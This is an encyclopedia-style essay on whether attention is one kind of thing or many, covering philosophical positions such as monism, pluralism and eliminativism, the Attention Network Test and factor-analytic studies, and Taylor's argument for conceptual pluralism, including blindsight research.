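# Is Attention One Kind of Thing or Many?

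## What is being asked when people ask whether attention is one thing?

"Attention" is the everyday word for what people do when they listen to one voice in a noisy room, watch a doorway, or hold a telephone number in mind long enough to dial it. In each case a person deals with one thing and ignores others. Experimental psychologists have studied attention since the nineteenth century, in adults, infants, monkeys, birds and bees, and few topics in the science of the mind have a larger literature. Yet psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether all this work concerns one phenomenon, several that share a name, or nothing that needs the name.

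The usual starting point is William James's claim, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), that "every one knows what attention is". James, an American philosopher and psychologist, described it as the mind taking possession, "in clear and vivid form", of one of several possible objects or trains of thought, and withdrawing from the rest to deal with that one effectively. For James, its opposite was a dazed state in which the eyes rest on nothing and sounds run together. Six years later the German psychologist Karl Groos asked "What is attention?" and found no generally recognised answer, only attempts that "diverge in the most disturbing manner".

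Both remarks can be true. People can recognise a thing without agreeing on what it is, as they did with gold for most of history. Thirteen pages after the famous sentence, James also divided attention into kinds. It could be directed at objects of sense or at ideas, and it could be passive or voluntary. It could also be immediate, when the thing is interesting in itself, or derived, when the interest comes from the thing's connection to something else, as when a faint tap on the window-pane is a lover's signal. These divisions are consistent with his opening claim, because they are all kinds of attention.

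James's contemporaries disputed whether attention was a distinct activity. In *Human Attention as a Philosophical Problem*, the historian of science D. Graham Burnett (2025) recounts that James thought some special activity deserved the name, while the English idealist F. H. Bradley thought none did. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosophers Gilbert Ryle and Alan White also avoided tying attention to any particular mental process. White held that saying someone is attending conveys only that the person's activities, whatever they are, have a focus, and not what is going on in the person's mind.

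### Two laboratory tasks

Much of the later argument relies on two experimental procedures. One is dichotic listening, which Colin Cherry used in 1953. A participant hears a different stream of speech in each ear and repeats one of them aloud. Participants could repeat the stream they were following but could report little about the other beyond basic features such as pitch or loudness. In 1959 Neville Moray found that participants sometimes noticed their own name in the ignored ear, so the same task shows both attention that the listener directs and attention that a sound captures. Donald Broadbent explained the poor reports by proposing a filter that blocks the ignored stream before the listener has worked out its meaning. Others replied that listeners fully process both streams and select between them only at the point of decision.

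Michael Posner developed spatial cueing in the 1970s. The participant keeps their eyes on a central point while a cue appears, either a flash at one of two places off to the side or a symbol such as an arrow in the centre. A target then appears at one of the two places, and the participant presses a button on seeing it. On most trials, say four in five, the cue is valid, meaning the target appears where the cue indicated. On the rest, it appears at the other place. Compared with trials on which the cue gives no information, people do better after a valid cue and worse after an invalid one. Since the eyes have not moved, psychologists attribute the difference to attention. But they have measured only a difference in speed or accuracy between two sorts of trial, and they use "attention" to name either whatever causes that difference or the difference itself.

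### Four separate questions

Someone who asks whether the listener in headphones and the viewer waiting for a target are doing the same thing may be asking any of several questions. Burnett quotes the philosopher Christopher Mole, who complained in 2011 about disclaimers in the psychological literature that "attention" is ambiguous, or ill-defined, or a family resemblance term (one whose instances overlap in various ways but share no common feature), or that it refers to nothing. These are different claims, since an ambiguous word has more than one meaning, while a word that refers to nothing may have a single clear meaning, as "unicorn" does.

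The first question is whether attention exists. Entity eliminativism is the view that it does not, and it is hard to find anyone who holds that view. In a 2011 paper titled "There is no such thing as attention", the psychologist Britt Anderson argued that attention is an effect rather than a cause, which implies that it exists. Alan Allport made a similarly limited denial in 1993, writing that there can be no such thing as attention "qua causal mechanism". Mole believes that attention exists but expects that no one will find a process in the brain that is attention. According to Burnett, Mole classes attention with haste. People really do act hastily, but no bodily process is the haste.

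A separate question is whether there is one *concept* of attention. *Attention, Psychology and Pluralism*, by the philosopher Henry Taylor, distinguishes monism from conceptual pluralism. Monists think that one account, usually a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, covers everything that properly counts as attention. Most philosophers who write about attention are monists, including Mole, Jesse Prinz, Sebastian Watzl, Carolyn Dicey Jennings and Wayne Wu, though they disagree about the conditions (Wu's, for instance, concern selection for action). A monist can accept that psychologists use several narrower concepts, as long as there is also an overarching one. Conceptual pluralists accept the narrower concepts but deny that any overarching one is important to science. In the version Taylor has in mind, different purposes call for different concepts, much as biologists group organisms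 into species by ancestry for some purposes and by interbreeding for others. A pluralist could also think that psychologists have simply used the word carelessly.

Another question is whether attention is a natural kind, meaning a category whose members share enough, for a common reason, that researchers can expect what they learn about some to hold for others. Natural kind pluralism says that the things called attention are too different for that, even if one definition fits them all. A further, practical question is whether science should keep the word. Conceptual eliminativists think it should not. In 2019, Bernhard Hommel and colleagues urged scientists to stop using it, and Anderson, too, later adopted the label "terminological eliminativism".

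Psychologists often answer two of these questions at once. Elizabeth Styles wrote in a 1997 textbook that there is no single concept of attention, and that the word is "the name for a variety of psychological phenomena". Her second claim is about phenomena rather than concepts, and it could be true even if the first were false, just as "pet" is a single concept that covers a variety of animals. When Marisa Carrasco reported in 2011 a consensus that attention "is not a unitary construct", the phrase could have referred to either the concept or the phenomena.

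An example from the philosopher Paul Griffiths, which Taylor also uses, shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. Consider the category of objects beyond the orbit of the moon. It has a single definition, since being an object and being farther out than the moon's orbit are necessary and sufficient for membership. But Neptune, a comet and a distant galaxy have little else in common, so learning about one gives us little reason to expect anything of the others. The category is not a natural kind, and astronomers don't use it in their theories. Similarly, proving monism about attention would show that attention has a definition, but not whether the definition picks out anything worth a science of its own or whether we should keep the word.

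Other combinations are possible, and some have defenders. In 1998, Harold Pashler and James Johnston took "attention" to have one meaning but to apply to many distinct processes, which combines monism about the concept with pluralism about the kind. Biologists use several concepts of species and still keep the word, and physics teachers keep the term "frictionless plane" although no such planes exist. But these questions are not completely independent. If nothing is attention, there is no question about what kind of thing it is. And if all cases of attention shared an essence that nothing else had, the monist could use it to define attention, though not necessarily in the way psychologists do.

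### What attention would need in order to be a natural kind

Philosophers also disagree about what natural kinds are, and what attention would have to be like to count as one depends on the account. Traditionally, the members of a kind share an essence, a property that each of them must have and nothing else has, and that usually lies in their inner make-up. Every sample of water, for example, consists of molecules with a certain structure. Attention would need an inner property, presumably a process in the brain or an organisation of the mind, that is present in every case of attention, including when the listener follows one voice and when the viewer waits for the target, and absent everywhere else. A definition alone would not be enough. "Object beyond the moon's orbit" can be defined, but the definition specifies only where a thing is.

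Many philosophers of science think that few categories in any science meet this standard. Even for the best examples, such as water, everyday concepts do not follow the essence very closely. Barbara Malt found in 1994 that adults' judgments about whether a liquid is water do not track their beliefs about how much H2O it contains. They called sewer water "water" but denied that tea was water, even though they believed that tea was almost entirely H2O and that sewer water contained much less. The way people use the word "attention" may likewise be a poor guide to the underlying kind, if there is one.

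Richard Boyd's account of kinds, which dates from the late 1980s, is now dominant in the philosophy of biology and psychology. Boyd calls kinds "homeostatic property clusters". Many properties that matter to the science in question must regularly occur together, though any one member of the kind may lack some of them. A common mechanism must also produce these properties. The mechanism explains why they occur together and why finding them in some members justifies expecting them in the rest.

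James's list of the immediate effects of attention is a candidate cluster. He said that attention makes people perceive, conceive, distinguish and remember better, and that it shortens their reaction times. For attention to be one kind on Boyd's account, these effects would mostly have to occur together across listening, looking and thinking, and one mechanism would have to produce them. If one mechanism produced the gain in speed after a valid cue, and a largely unrelated one produced the listener's better grasp of the voice in one ear, James's list would mix the effects of different things.

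On a looser account, a category is a natural kind if it supports a science's predictions and explanations. P. D. Magnus adds that the science could not have had that success without the category. "Round green things" fails because it includes Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. For attention to qualify, findings from one task would have to carry over to others, and do so better than a narrower category such as "visual attention to places" would allow. Memory experiments that use retro-cueing offer an example of the sort of result that would count. In these experiments, an arrow appears after a display has gone and points to where one of its items was. The arrow improves memory for that item, much as an arrow shown in advance improves detection of a target. A defender of attention as a kind would need many such parallels, since one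 is weak evidence on its own.

### When a category is neither a kind nor not one

Taylor (2018) argues in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds* that there is no fact of the matter about whether some mental categories are natural kinds.

Taylor finds three points that Boyd's account leaves open. First, the cluster must contain a large number of properties, but "large" is vague. Second, properties can be described coarsely or finely, and things that match under a coarse description may differ under a fine one. Third, a theorist can describe a mechanism's inputs, outputs and intermediate steps at any level of detail, and whether they count one mechanism or several depends on the level they choose.

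The debate over whether concepts form a natural kind has stalled on these points. Daniel Weiskopf argues that they do, partly because all concepts can combine with others (WOODEN and SPOON give WOODEN SPOON) and all are stored in long-term memory. Edouard Machery accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. He divides concepts into prototypes (which encode typical features), exemplars (memories of instances) and theories, and argues that the three play different parts in combination and are probably stored according to different rules. Both philosophers apply Boyd's criteria, which do not specify how fine the comparison should be.

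Taylor therefore proposes to stop using Boyd's account to sort categories into natural kinds and others, and to examine the role that shared properties play in actual research. Emotions are one of two test cases. On one view, all emotions are affective appraisals, felt evaluations of a situation that move an animal to act. Researchers used this broad idea to predict that mammals such as lambs should show emotional reactions, which was their reason for running experiments on lambs. The predictions they tested, however, came from narrower categories. An animal that appraises an event as sudden should startle, and its heart rate should rise. An animal that appraises it as novel should turn to look, and its heart rate should vary. These predictions did well. The broad category was thus useful as background motivation for the research, but much less useful than its subdivisions. Psychological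 practice doesn't settle whether this is enough for a natural kind, and Taylor concludes that emotions are neither determinately a kind nor determinately not one. Taylor reaches the same conclusion about concepts after a similar study of research on how they combine.

Taylor claims that, while the science stays as it is, there is nothing for psychologists to find out about kind status. This depends on the premise, which some readers will reject, that a category's role in successful science is part of what *makes* it a kind. Anyone who takes that role to be only evidence of kindhood can accept the whole story about the lambs and say that it leaves us ignorant. If Taylor is right, though, kind status is indeterminate, and neither side of a common argument about vocabulary can rely on its premise. Griffiths and Machery inferred that psychology should drop the words "emotion" and "concept" because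 neither names a natural kind, while their opponents defended the words on the ground that they do.

Taylor offers indeterminacy as an option for other mental faculties, but says that a case for any of them would need further argument. For attention, that argument would have to identify a property that its varieties share. The obvious candidate is selection, the use of some available information rather than other information in further processing or in action. The argument would also have to show that selection serves in psychology, much as affective appraisal does in the work on lambs, as a background assumption behind more specific predictions.

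| Position | Claim | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Monism about attention | One account covers everything that properly counts as attention | Mole, Prinz, Watzl, Jennings, Wu |
| Conceptual pluralism | Science uses several concepts of attention, and no overarching one does important work | Taylor; Styles's remark leans this way |
| Natural kind pluralism | The instances are too unlike one another to form one natural kind | Pashler and Johnston |
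| Conceptual eliminativism | Science should stop using the term or concept | Hommel and colleagues; Anderson in later work |
| Entity eliminativism | There is no such thing as attention | No clear defender, despite Anderson's title of 2011 |
| Indeterminacy of kind status | A category may be neither determinately a natural kind nor determinately not one | Taylor, for emotions and concepts only |

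## Do the varieties of attention come apart in experiments?

Psychologists sort attention into varieties in two main ways, by what it does and by what it selects. In 1990 Michael Posner and Steven Petersen proposed that three networks of brain areas carry out three functions. Alerting produces and maintains a state of readiness, orienting selects information from the senses, and executive attention resolves conflict between possible responses. In 2011 Marvin Chun, Julie Golomb and Nicholas Turk-Browne instead distinguished external attention, which selects among things we sense, such as places and colours, from internal attention, which selects among memories, goals and possible responses. The two schemes group cases differently. A flash at the side of a screen prompts orienting, and the attention it draws is external. A retro-cue, which directs attention to a remembered item, works in a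 similar way, but the attention it draws is internal.

Listing varieties of attention does not show that they are separate abilities. Evidence that they are separate could come from people who are good at one but average at another, or from experiments that change how well one works without affecting the others. A single half-hour test has produced much evidence of both kinds.

### The Attention Network Test

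Fan, McCandliss and colleagues (2002), in *Testing the Efficiency and Independence of Attentional Networks*, combined spatial cueing with an older task in which people respond to a target and ignore its neighbours. The participant looks at a cross in the middle of a screen. A row of five arrows appears just above or below the cross, and the participant presses a left or right key to indicate which way the middle arrow points. The four outer arrows, the "flankers", point the same way as the middle one on congruent trials and the opposite way on incongruent trials. On neutral trials, plain lines replace them.

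A brief cue may appear half a second before the row. A centre cue is an asterisk on the cross, and a double cue is a pair of asterisks at the two places where the row could appear. Both signal that the row is coming but not where. A spatial cue is a single asterisk that, in this test, always appears where the row will. The remaining trials have no cue.

Forty adults aged 20 to 44 took the test twice in one day, with 288 scored trials each time. These were their average reaction times in milliseconds:

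| Flankers | No cue | Centre cue | Double cue | Spatial cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 530 | 490 | 479 | 446 |
| Incongruent | 605 | 585 | 574 | 515 |
| Neutral | 529 | 483 | 472 | 442 |

Three subtractions turn such times into scores. For example, an imaginary participant might have times equal to the averages in the table. Averaged over the three kinds of flanker, this person takes 555 milliseconds without a cue and 508 with a double cue. The double cue adds a warning but no information about place, so the difference of 47 milliseconds is the alerting score. The average is 519 with a centre cue and 468 with a spatial cue. Both cues give warning, but only the spatial cue shows where to look, so the difference of 51 milliseconds is the orienting score. Averaged over all four cue conditions, this person takes 570 milliseconds with incongruent flankers and 486 with congruent ones.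 The executive score is the difference of 84 milliseconds, which is the delay caused by the conflict.

A high executive score is bad, since it means the flankers interfered more. A high alerting score is harder to interpret, because a person can get one by making good use of warnings or by responding slowly without them.

Participants varied around these averages, with standard deviations of 18, 21 and 25 milliseconds, and Fan and colleagues wanted to know whether the scores varied together. With both sessions combined, alerting scores correlated with orienting scores at .08 and with executive scores at .05, and orienting scores correlated with executive scores at −.12. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicted the other perfectly, and 0 that it did not help predict it.) None of these correlations differed significantly from zero. Fan and colleagues took this as a sign that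 the test measures three independent abilities, and Taylor later drew on the same test in arguing that psychology uses several concepts of attention.

### Networks that affect one another

The table also contains evidence against independence. Without a cue, responses were 75 milliseconds slower with incongruent flankers than with congruent ones. The difference was 95 milliseconds after a centre or double cue and 69 after a spatial cue, so the executive score depends on the cue. The benefit of a spatial cue also depends on the flankers. Responses were faster after a spatial cue than after a centre cue by 44 milliseconds when the flankers were congruent and by 70 when they were incongruent.

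To explain this pattern, Fan and colleagues proposed that a spatial cue lets people focus on the middle arrow before the flankers appear. People who get no warning, they suggested, are less alert and slower to respond, which may give them more time to resolve the conflict. The researchers also suspected that the small size of the arrows contributed. A version for seven-year-olds, with fish instead of arrows, produced neither effect.

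With adults, however, the result has held up. MacLeod, Lawrence and colleagues (*Appraising the ANT*, 2010) pooled 15 studies with 1,129 healthy participants and found an interaction between cues and flankers in every study. They also found several significant correlations between the scores that a sample of forty could easily have missed. They concluded that the networks, as this test measures them, are not independent. Fan (*Testing the behavioral interaction and integration of attentional networks*, 2009) reported that a valid cue helps people overcome conflict and an invalid one makes it harder.

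These interactions rule out the simplest version of the three-network picture, in which each network adds or removes its own fixed number of milliseconds. They do not show that the networks are a single mechanism, because two separate mechanisms that contribute to the same reaction time can interact in the same way. For example, new brakes shorten a car's stopping distance by more metres at high speed than at low speed, even though the brakes and the engine are separate parts.

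### Why weak correlations may mean little

A low correlation between two scores is informative only if each score is reliable, meaning that people score about the same when they retake the test. If forty people were weighed on a scale that added a large random error each time, the readings would hardly correlate with their waist measurements, even though weight and waist size are closely related.

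The scores in the Attention Network Test are not very reliable. In the original study, people's overall speed correlated at .87 between two sessions, but their executive scores correlated at .77, their orienting scores at .61 and their alerting scores at only .52. MacLeod and colleagues compared scores from two halves of the same session and estimated the reliability at .81 for executive attention, .55 for orienting and .38 for alerting. Reliability has been much lower in some samples. *The interplay between cognitive biases, attention control, and social anxiety symptoms* (2023), which had usable data from 147 people, reported a reliability of .05 for orienting. A score that unreliable is almost entirely noise, so it cannot correlate strongly with any other measure.

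Even if two scores reflect exactly the same ability, the highest correlation to expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For alerting and orienting in the original study, that is √(.52 × .61), or about .56. The observed correlation in the first session was .10, but with only forty people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −.2 to .4. The result is therefore evidence against a single ability behind both scores, but not against a large overlap, because a true correlation of .7 would have shown up as about .4. If MacLeod and colleagues' lower reliability estimates are right, the maximum drops to .46, and the case for separate abilities is weaker still.

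Much of the trouble comes from subtraction. Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*, set out the reason. People who are fast in one condition are usually fast in the other, so taking the difference removes most of what distinguishes one person from another. The random error in the two averages, meanwhile, adds up. If the two averages have equal spread, the reliability of their difference is

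(average reliability − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them).

Psychologists subtract one average from another to isolate attention from general speed, but the difference can be much less reliable than either average. If two averages each have a reliability of .90 and correlate at .80, their difference has a reliability of (.90 − .80) ÷ (1 − .80), which is .50.

The scoring method also affects the results. In *The effect of considering eye movement time in evaluating the efficiency of attentional networks* (2024), alerting and orienting scores correlated at −.50 by the usual method, but at −.08 once the researchers removed the time participants spent moving their eyes. In *Reliable Attention Network Scores and Mutually Inhibited Inter-network Relationships*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2015) attributed low reliability partly to the design of the test, including carry-over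 from one trial to the next. These problems make the correlations between the three scores poor evidence for either side. A stronger test needs more people and more than one task for each ability.

### Batteries of tasks

Several research groups have given large numbers of people a battery of attention tasks and then run a factor analysis on the scores. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between the scores. A task "loads" on a factor to the extent that its scores vary with that factor. If attention were a single ability, one factor should account for most of the correlation between scores.

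Huang, Mo and Li (2012), in *Measuring the Interrelations among Multiple Paradigms of Visual Attention*, came closest to finding a single factor behind performance on attention tasks. They tested 257 people on nine tasks, including searching a display for a target, counting, tracking moving objects, choosing between responses and spotting changes. Over nearly 1.3 million trials, scores on all nine tasks correlated with a general attention factor, which accounted for 35 per cent of the variation in scores. Some participants also did eight further tasks, and the factor was unrelated to those measuring attentional capture (the pull of a conspicuous but irrelevant item) and inhibition of return (slowness to return attention to a place it has just left). Both effects are involuntary, so the result may reflect a real difference between attention that people direct and attention that a stimulus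 captures. But psychologists usually measure both effects by subtracting one score from another, which can add noise and may partly explain the low correlations.

Treviño, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How do we measure attention?*, expected to find the same factor and did not. They tested 636 people online with 14 tests, six from the laboratory and eight that clinicians use on patients. They analysed the scores of 357 people first and kept the other 279 for checking the result. Five factors fitted best:

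- attentional capacity, which included tracking moving objects and remembering shapes
- search
- memory for strings of digits
- arithmetic
- sustained attention, with a single test

A model with only one factor fitted badly in both groups. Yet the largest factor in the first analysis accounted for 34.5 per cent of the variation, almost exactly the share that Huang and colleagues had found. The results of the two studies are similar in how much the tests have in common, but differ on whether the remaining variation has a structure of its own. That depends heavily on which tests are used. Arithmetic was bound to differ from the other tests, and Treviño and colleagues concluded that neither arithmetic nor digit memory tests attention.

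The flanker task, which supplies the executive score in the Attention Network Test, loaded on none of the five factors. Low reliability does not seem to be the reason, because the task's estimated reliability in this sample was .85.

Treviño and colleagues knew of only one other study of this kind, in which Skogsberg and colleagues (2015) gave 11 tasks to 222 students and found four clusters: spatiotemporal, global, transient and sustained attention. Tracking moving objects was the only task that all three batteries shared, so it is hard to tell whether one team's general factor is the same as another's capacity factor. The factors' names don't help much, because researchers choose them after seeing which tasks correlate.

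### Testing the taxonomies directly

Unlike these batteries, the one in *Older yet Sharp* (Souza, Frischkorn and Oberauer, 2024) was built to test an existing taxonomy, that of Chun and colleagues. The researchers gave 11 tasks to 172 younger and 174 older adults. Three tasks tested attention to places, four tested attention to features such as colour, and four tested attention to items in working memory, the short-term store of whatever a person is currently using. Each task had a control condition and a condition in which people had to focus on part of the information, so the researchers could separate how well people focused from how well they did the task in general.

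Overall performance correlated strongly across all the domains (between .55 and .87), but the effects of focusing hardly correlated. The relation between attention to places and one of the measures of attention to features even changed sign from one age group to the other. Souza and colleagues would have found something like a general attention factor if they had recorded only overall performance, but it more or less disappeared once they removed what the control condition already required.

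The study is relevant to the parallel between spatial cues and retro-cues, both of which help on average. Among older adults, however, the benefit from attending to places and the benefit from attending to memories correlated at only .26 (credible range .04 to .52). For younger adults, the range was so wide (−.70 to .89) that the estimate is uninformative. The reason was again low reliability, which was only .01 for the younger group's factor for focusing on places. Souza and colleagues conclude that focused attention is not a single ability. This fits their data, but the data from younger adults hardly test it.

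The domains of the taxonomy were not very unified either. Attention to features required two factors, one for tasks that involved judging the centre of a cloud of dots and another for tasks that involved judging how many items there were.

Executive attention has a similar problem. Two standard measures of it are flanker tasks and Stroop tasks, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Draheim (2024) notes that the two typically share less than 2 per cent of their variance, a correlation below about .14. Rey-Mermet and colleagues tested whether noise could explain this. They reanalysed six datasets, each with three to eight tasks, using a model that treats a quick decision as the build-up of evidence to a threshold. The model separates how fast a person gathers evidence from how cautious they are. The researchers estimated each person's parameters jointly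 with the correlations and the measurement error. The tasks still did not correlate or form a factor.

If that is right, it is a problem for the argument that Posner's three varieties are distinct, as well as for the idea of one general ability. Two tests of executive attention correlate as weakly with each other as executive scores do with orienting scores. If the low correlation between executive and orienting scores is evidence that they are different things, then by the same reasoning executive attention is several things too. Applied consistently, this reasoning would lead to nearly as many kinds of attention as there are tasks.

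Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, reach a more favourable conclusion with different measures. They gave 255 students 24 tasks, six of which measured attention control, and repeated all of them two weeks later. None of the six was scored as a difference between reaction times, and all were reliable within a session. Three were established tasks: looking away from a flash to catch a target on the other side, reacting to a signal after an unpredictable wait, and holding back a habitual key press. The other three were newer versions of the Stroop, flanker and Simon tasks that combine two sorts of conflict. Each set of three formed its own factor, and the two factors correlated at .80 the first time and .74 the second. Robison and colleagues consider the factors overlapping but distinct, and see no reason to give up attention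 control as a construct.

Performance at waiting for a signal, which looks like a test of alerting, correlated with performance at looking away from a flash, a test of control. In the Attention Network Test, however, alerting and executive scores were unrelated. One possible reason for the difference is that Robison and colleagues avoided the noise that subtraction adds. Another is that their scores still reflected general speed, which subtraction removes.

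### What a common factor might be

The second possibility is serious because the factor for the three newer tasks correlated at .90 with a factor for processing speed. Robison and colleagues measured processing speed with simple choices and comparisons of letters and digits. On the first attempt, a single factor was enough to account for both sets of tasks. On the second, the correlation was .82 and the evidence for separating the two factors was mixed. In *Subdomains of executive function correlate with accuracy on a change detection task* (2026), a factor analysis of 13 scores gave three factors that accounted for 40 per cent of the variance, and one combined attention with processing speed.

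Tsukahara, Mashburn and colleagues (2025) disagree that speed explains the overlap. In *Faster, Smarter, and More Attentive*, they argue that control of attention has its own fundamental role in linking basic sensory processes to intelligence, and that it involves more than resolving conflict. Nearly every test of attention rewards quick and accurate responses, so a person who is quick at everything will look attentive, which is a problem for both sides.

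General intelligence could also explain why the tests correlate. Huang and colleagues' factor correlated with it, and Treviño and colleagues thought that any general factor in their data was more likely to be intelligence than attention. Age could contribute too, because their participants were between 18 and 81. If older people are slower on most tests, that alone will make the tests correlate.

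Motivation is harder to rule out. Someone who is trying hard will do better on every task than someone who wants to go home. Robison and colleagues estimated that the particular day of testing, which would include tiredness, stress and passing changes in effort, accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation, while lasting differences between people accounted for 46 per cent. A bad day is therefore an unlikely explanation for the correlations. A lasting difference in diligence could still explain them, because a student who works hard at every session looks the same in this analysis as a student with a lasting ability.

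### From separate abilities to separate kinds

If better tests showed that people's skill at attending to places doesn't predict their skill at attending to memories, we would be wrong to describe anyone as simply good or bad at attention. But the two might still belong to one natural kind. Similarly, a climber can have very strong hands and ordinary calves, because training, injury and inheritance affect particular muscles, even though the muscles of the hand and calf are both skeletal muscle and contract by the same mechanism.

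A mechanism that everyone shares can also fail to show up in correlations. Souza and colleagues' younger participants benefited from focusing on a place, but they did not differ consistently in how much they benefited. If a mechanism works about equally well in all healthy young adults, it will produce a clear average effect but no individual differences for a factor analysis to find. This is one reason tasks that work well in experiments are often useless for comparing people.

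On Richard Boyd's account, properties that regularly occur together form a kind when a common mechanism lies behind them. Correlations across people are indirect evidence about mechanisms. Experiments that interfere with one function and spare another give more direct evidence, and Fan and colleagues cite some in monkeys that link each network to a different chemical messenger in the brain. Even so, a theorist who describes mechanisms coarsely could treat the three networks as parts of one larger system, much as the muscles of the hand and the calf belong to one muscular system.

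A general factor has the opposite weakness, since several unrelated mechanisms would produce one if they all ran faster in some people than in others. In Treviño and colleagues' data, a model with five correlated factors fit the scores well, and so did a model that added a general factor above the five. The fits did not differ significantly, so they do little to settle which model is right. A person who scored high on all five factors might be using one mechanism for all of them or five separate mechanisms that each work well.

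## Does psychology use one concept of attention or several?

Two tests of attention can measure different abilities even if psychologists mean the same thing by "attention" in both cases. To find out what psychologists mean, Taylor looks at how they define the term, what they measure and what they want to explain. Taylor concludes in favor of a fairly strong form of conceptual pluralism, in which the different concepts refer to abilities that can occur without one another.

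Taylor supports this by describing three areas of research and arguing that "attention" means something different in each.

### Attention to a target the patient cannot see

One of the three areas is research on blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can detect things they deny seeing. The patient known as GY was blind in part of his visual field because a car accident at age eight had damaged the left side of his visual cortex. During an unrelated experiment, he mentioned that he had been trying to pay attention to things in the blind part. Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz tested whether he could and published the results in 1999. Taylor (2015) describes the experiment in detail in *Consciousness and the Heterogeneity of Attention*.

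The researchers used spatial cueing. The cue was either an arrow in the part of the visual field where GY could see or a pair of horizontal bars in the blind part. On some trials a small disc then appeared in the blind part, either where the cue had indicated or somewhere else, and on other trials no disc appeared. A tone sounded, and GY pressed a button if he felt that a disc had been there.

His guesses were better than chance in every condition. He was faster when the cue was valid, with no loss of accuracy, even when the cue was in the blind part, which the researchers had not expected. He never reported being aware of a disc, although they had asked about any awareness, including a feeling that something was there. He was equally unaware of the bars, and said, "I just listen for the beep and press a button."

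Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004), in *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, gave GY the harder task of judging whether a bar in the blind part of his visual field was horizontal or vertical. A valid cue again made him faster without making him less accurate. At one point he suggested that there were no bars and that the researchers were running a control condition.

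The researchers concluded that attention had improved GY's processing of a target without making him aware of it. Kentridge later defined attention as using information to help with a task that many stimuli might solve, and added that it should exclude some irrelevant stimuli. Selection is central to this concept, but Taylor argues that the researchers must have meant selection at a fairly high level. Everyone in the field already knew that eye movements and the early stages of vision select information without awareness, so another example would not have been worth reporting.

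### Attention without selection

Taylor's other two cases come from Posner's scheme. Posner and Mary Rothbart define executive attention by its "mechanisms for resolving conflicts among thoughts, feelings and responses". They use the concept to explain how people control themselves and their emotions. For that purpose, it matters whether someone can resolve a conflict. The definition does not mention selection, which appears only in their definition of orienting as "selection of information from sensory input".

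Alerting has been defined as "achieving and maintaining a state of high sensitivity to incoming stimuli". Researchers use this concept to study attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, because some people with the disorder have trouble staying sensitive to their surroundings. Sensitivity is a disposition, like fragility. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a sentry can be alert all night when nothing happens and there is nothing to select. Some researchers who study rats and mice call this state "non-selective attention".

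Taylor also argues that executive attention can occur without alerting. In the Attention Network Test, a trial with no cue and conflicting arrows requires people to resolve a conflict but gives them no warning. Other researchers found that cues and flankers interact, but this does not undermine the argument, which requires only that one kind of attention can occur without the other. However, people can be alert without a warning, and a participant waiting for the next row of arrows is already in something like a state of high sensitivity. The sentry is a clearer example of one occurring without the other, since he is alert but has no conflict to resolve.

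### Is selection part of every concept or of none?

A monist could object that executive attention involves selection, because participants must pick out the middle arrow. Taylor replies that *every* task in psychology involves selection. In many memory tests, for example, people must select information from a display, but no one concludes that selection is part of the concept of memory. If psychologists' tasks determined their concepts in this way, nearly all their concepts would be versions of selection, and the word would no longer distinguish anything.

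This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the task alone. Taylor accepts that it also counts against the opposite inference, since the fact that all tasks involve selection does not show that selection is absent from a concept.

The monist has a better argument, based on what the executive score measures. The score leaves out whatever the two kinds of trial have in common, such as finding the row of arrows, and keeps only the delay caused by the conflict. That delay seems to measure how hard it is to use one piece of information rather than another, which is selection. In the memory test, selecting from the display is only a step before what that test's score measures.

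Taylor thinks psychologists cannot understand executive attention in this way, because they carefully distinguish it from orienting. But orienting is selection from sensory input, so someone can deny that executive attention is orienting and still think it selects among thoughts or responses. Chun and colleagues use the term "internal attention" for this kind of selection.

Posner and Rothbart's definition leaves selection out, but that doesn't prove much either, because people who define a variety of something usually mention what distinguishes it from other varieties. A cyclist might define a mountain bike by its wide tyres and strong frame without mentioning that it has two wheels.

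Alerting is harder for the monist to explain. The monist could call it a disposition to select, but Taylor points out that having a disposition is different from exercising it, and Kentridge's definition is about the exercise. The monist could also say that alertness, like being awake, makes attention possible without being a form of it. The definition could then stand, but it would no longer cover everything psychologists call attention.

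Selection is therefore part of more concepts of attention than Taylor allows, but probably not all. It is also too broad to define attention by itself. In *What is Attention?*, Wu (2013) defends monism but agrees on this point, because the brain constantly selects information in ways that no one would count as attention.

### Three defences of a single concept

Taylor considers three replies a monist could make to these cases. One is that monism is not a theory about psychology. Perhaps philosophers are describing something that a whole person does, while psychologists study the mechanisms that make it possible. Taylor answers that the two disciplines do not divide the subject this way. Allport, a psychologist, is explicitly interested in what persons do, and self-control is certainly something a person does. Mole, a philosopher, thinks that a football team can attend, and a team is not a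 person. Taylor adds that if philosophers do have a separate concept, the result is "pluralism one level up". But a philosopher who only wants to describe the everyday concept could accept this without giving up any part of their view.

A bolder response is that all psychologists use the same concept, which refers to different things in different contexts, as the word "here" refers to different places. This is hard to reconcile with their definitions, which mention quite different features. Psychologists also introduced terms such as "alerting" to distinguish forms of attention, which they could not do if the terms expressed one concept. A sentry on a quiet night is alert but is not resolving a conflict, so even in a single context "alerting" can apply when a term for conflict resolution does not.

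The most promising defence of monism is that the concepts differ but fall under a more general one, as "triangle" and "circle" both fall under "shape". Taylor admits that no one could refute this, since a monist can always keep looking for the general concept. But that concept would have to cover every variety of attention and nothing else. Defining attention by its function, for example, would not be enough, because psychologists define working memory that way too. Taylor objects that a general concept would be unnecessary and that psychologists would have no use for it.

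### What a shared concept would cost

Taylor wants a reason to add a general concept of attention to the specific ones, and monists have offered few. Wu has called monism the most "optimistic" option, and Mole has shown that some arguments against it fail, but neither point is evidence that monism is true.

Taylor also finds the extra concept peculiar because it is supposed to be central to research, yet psychologists have not stated it and many deny that it exists. A monist might reply that psychologists are careless about their own concepts, but then it would be surprising if their usage were so unified.

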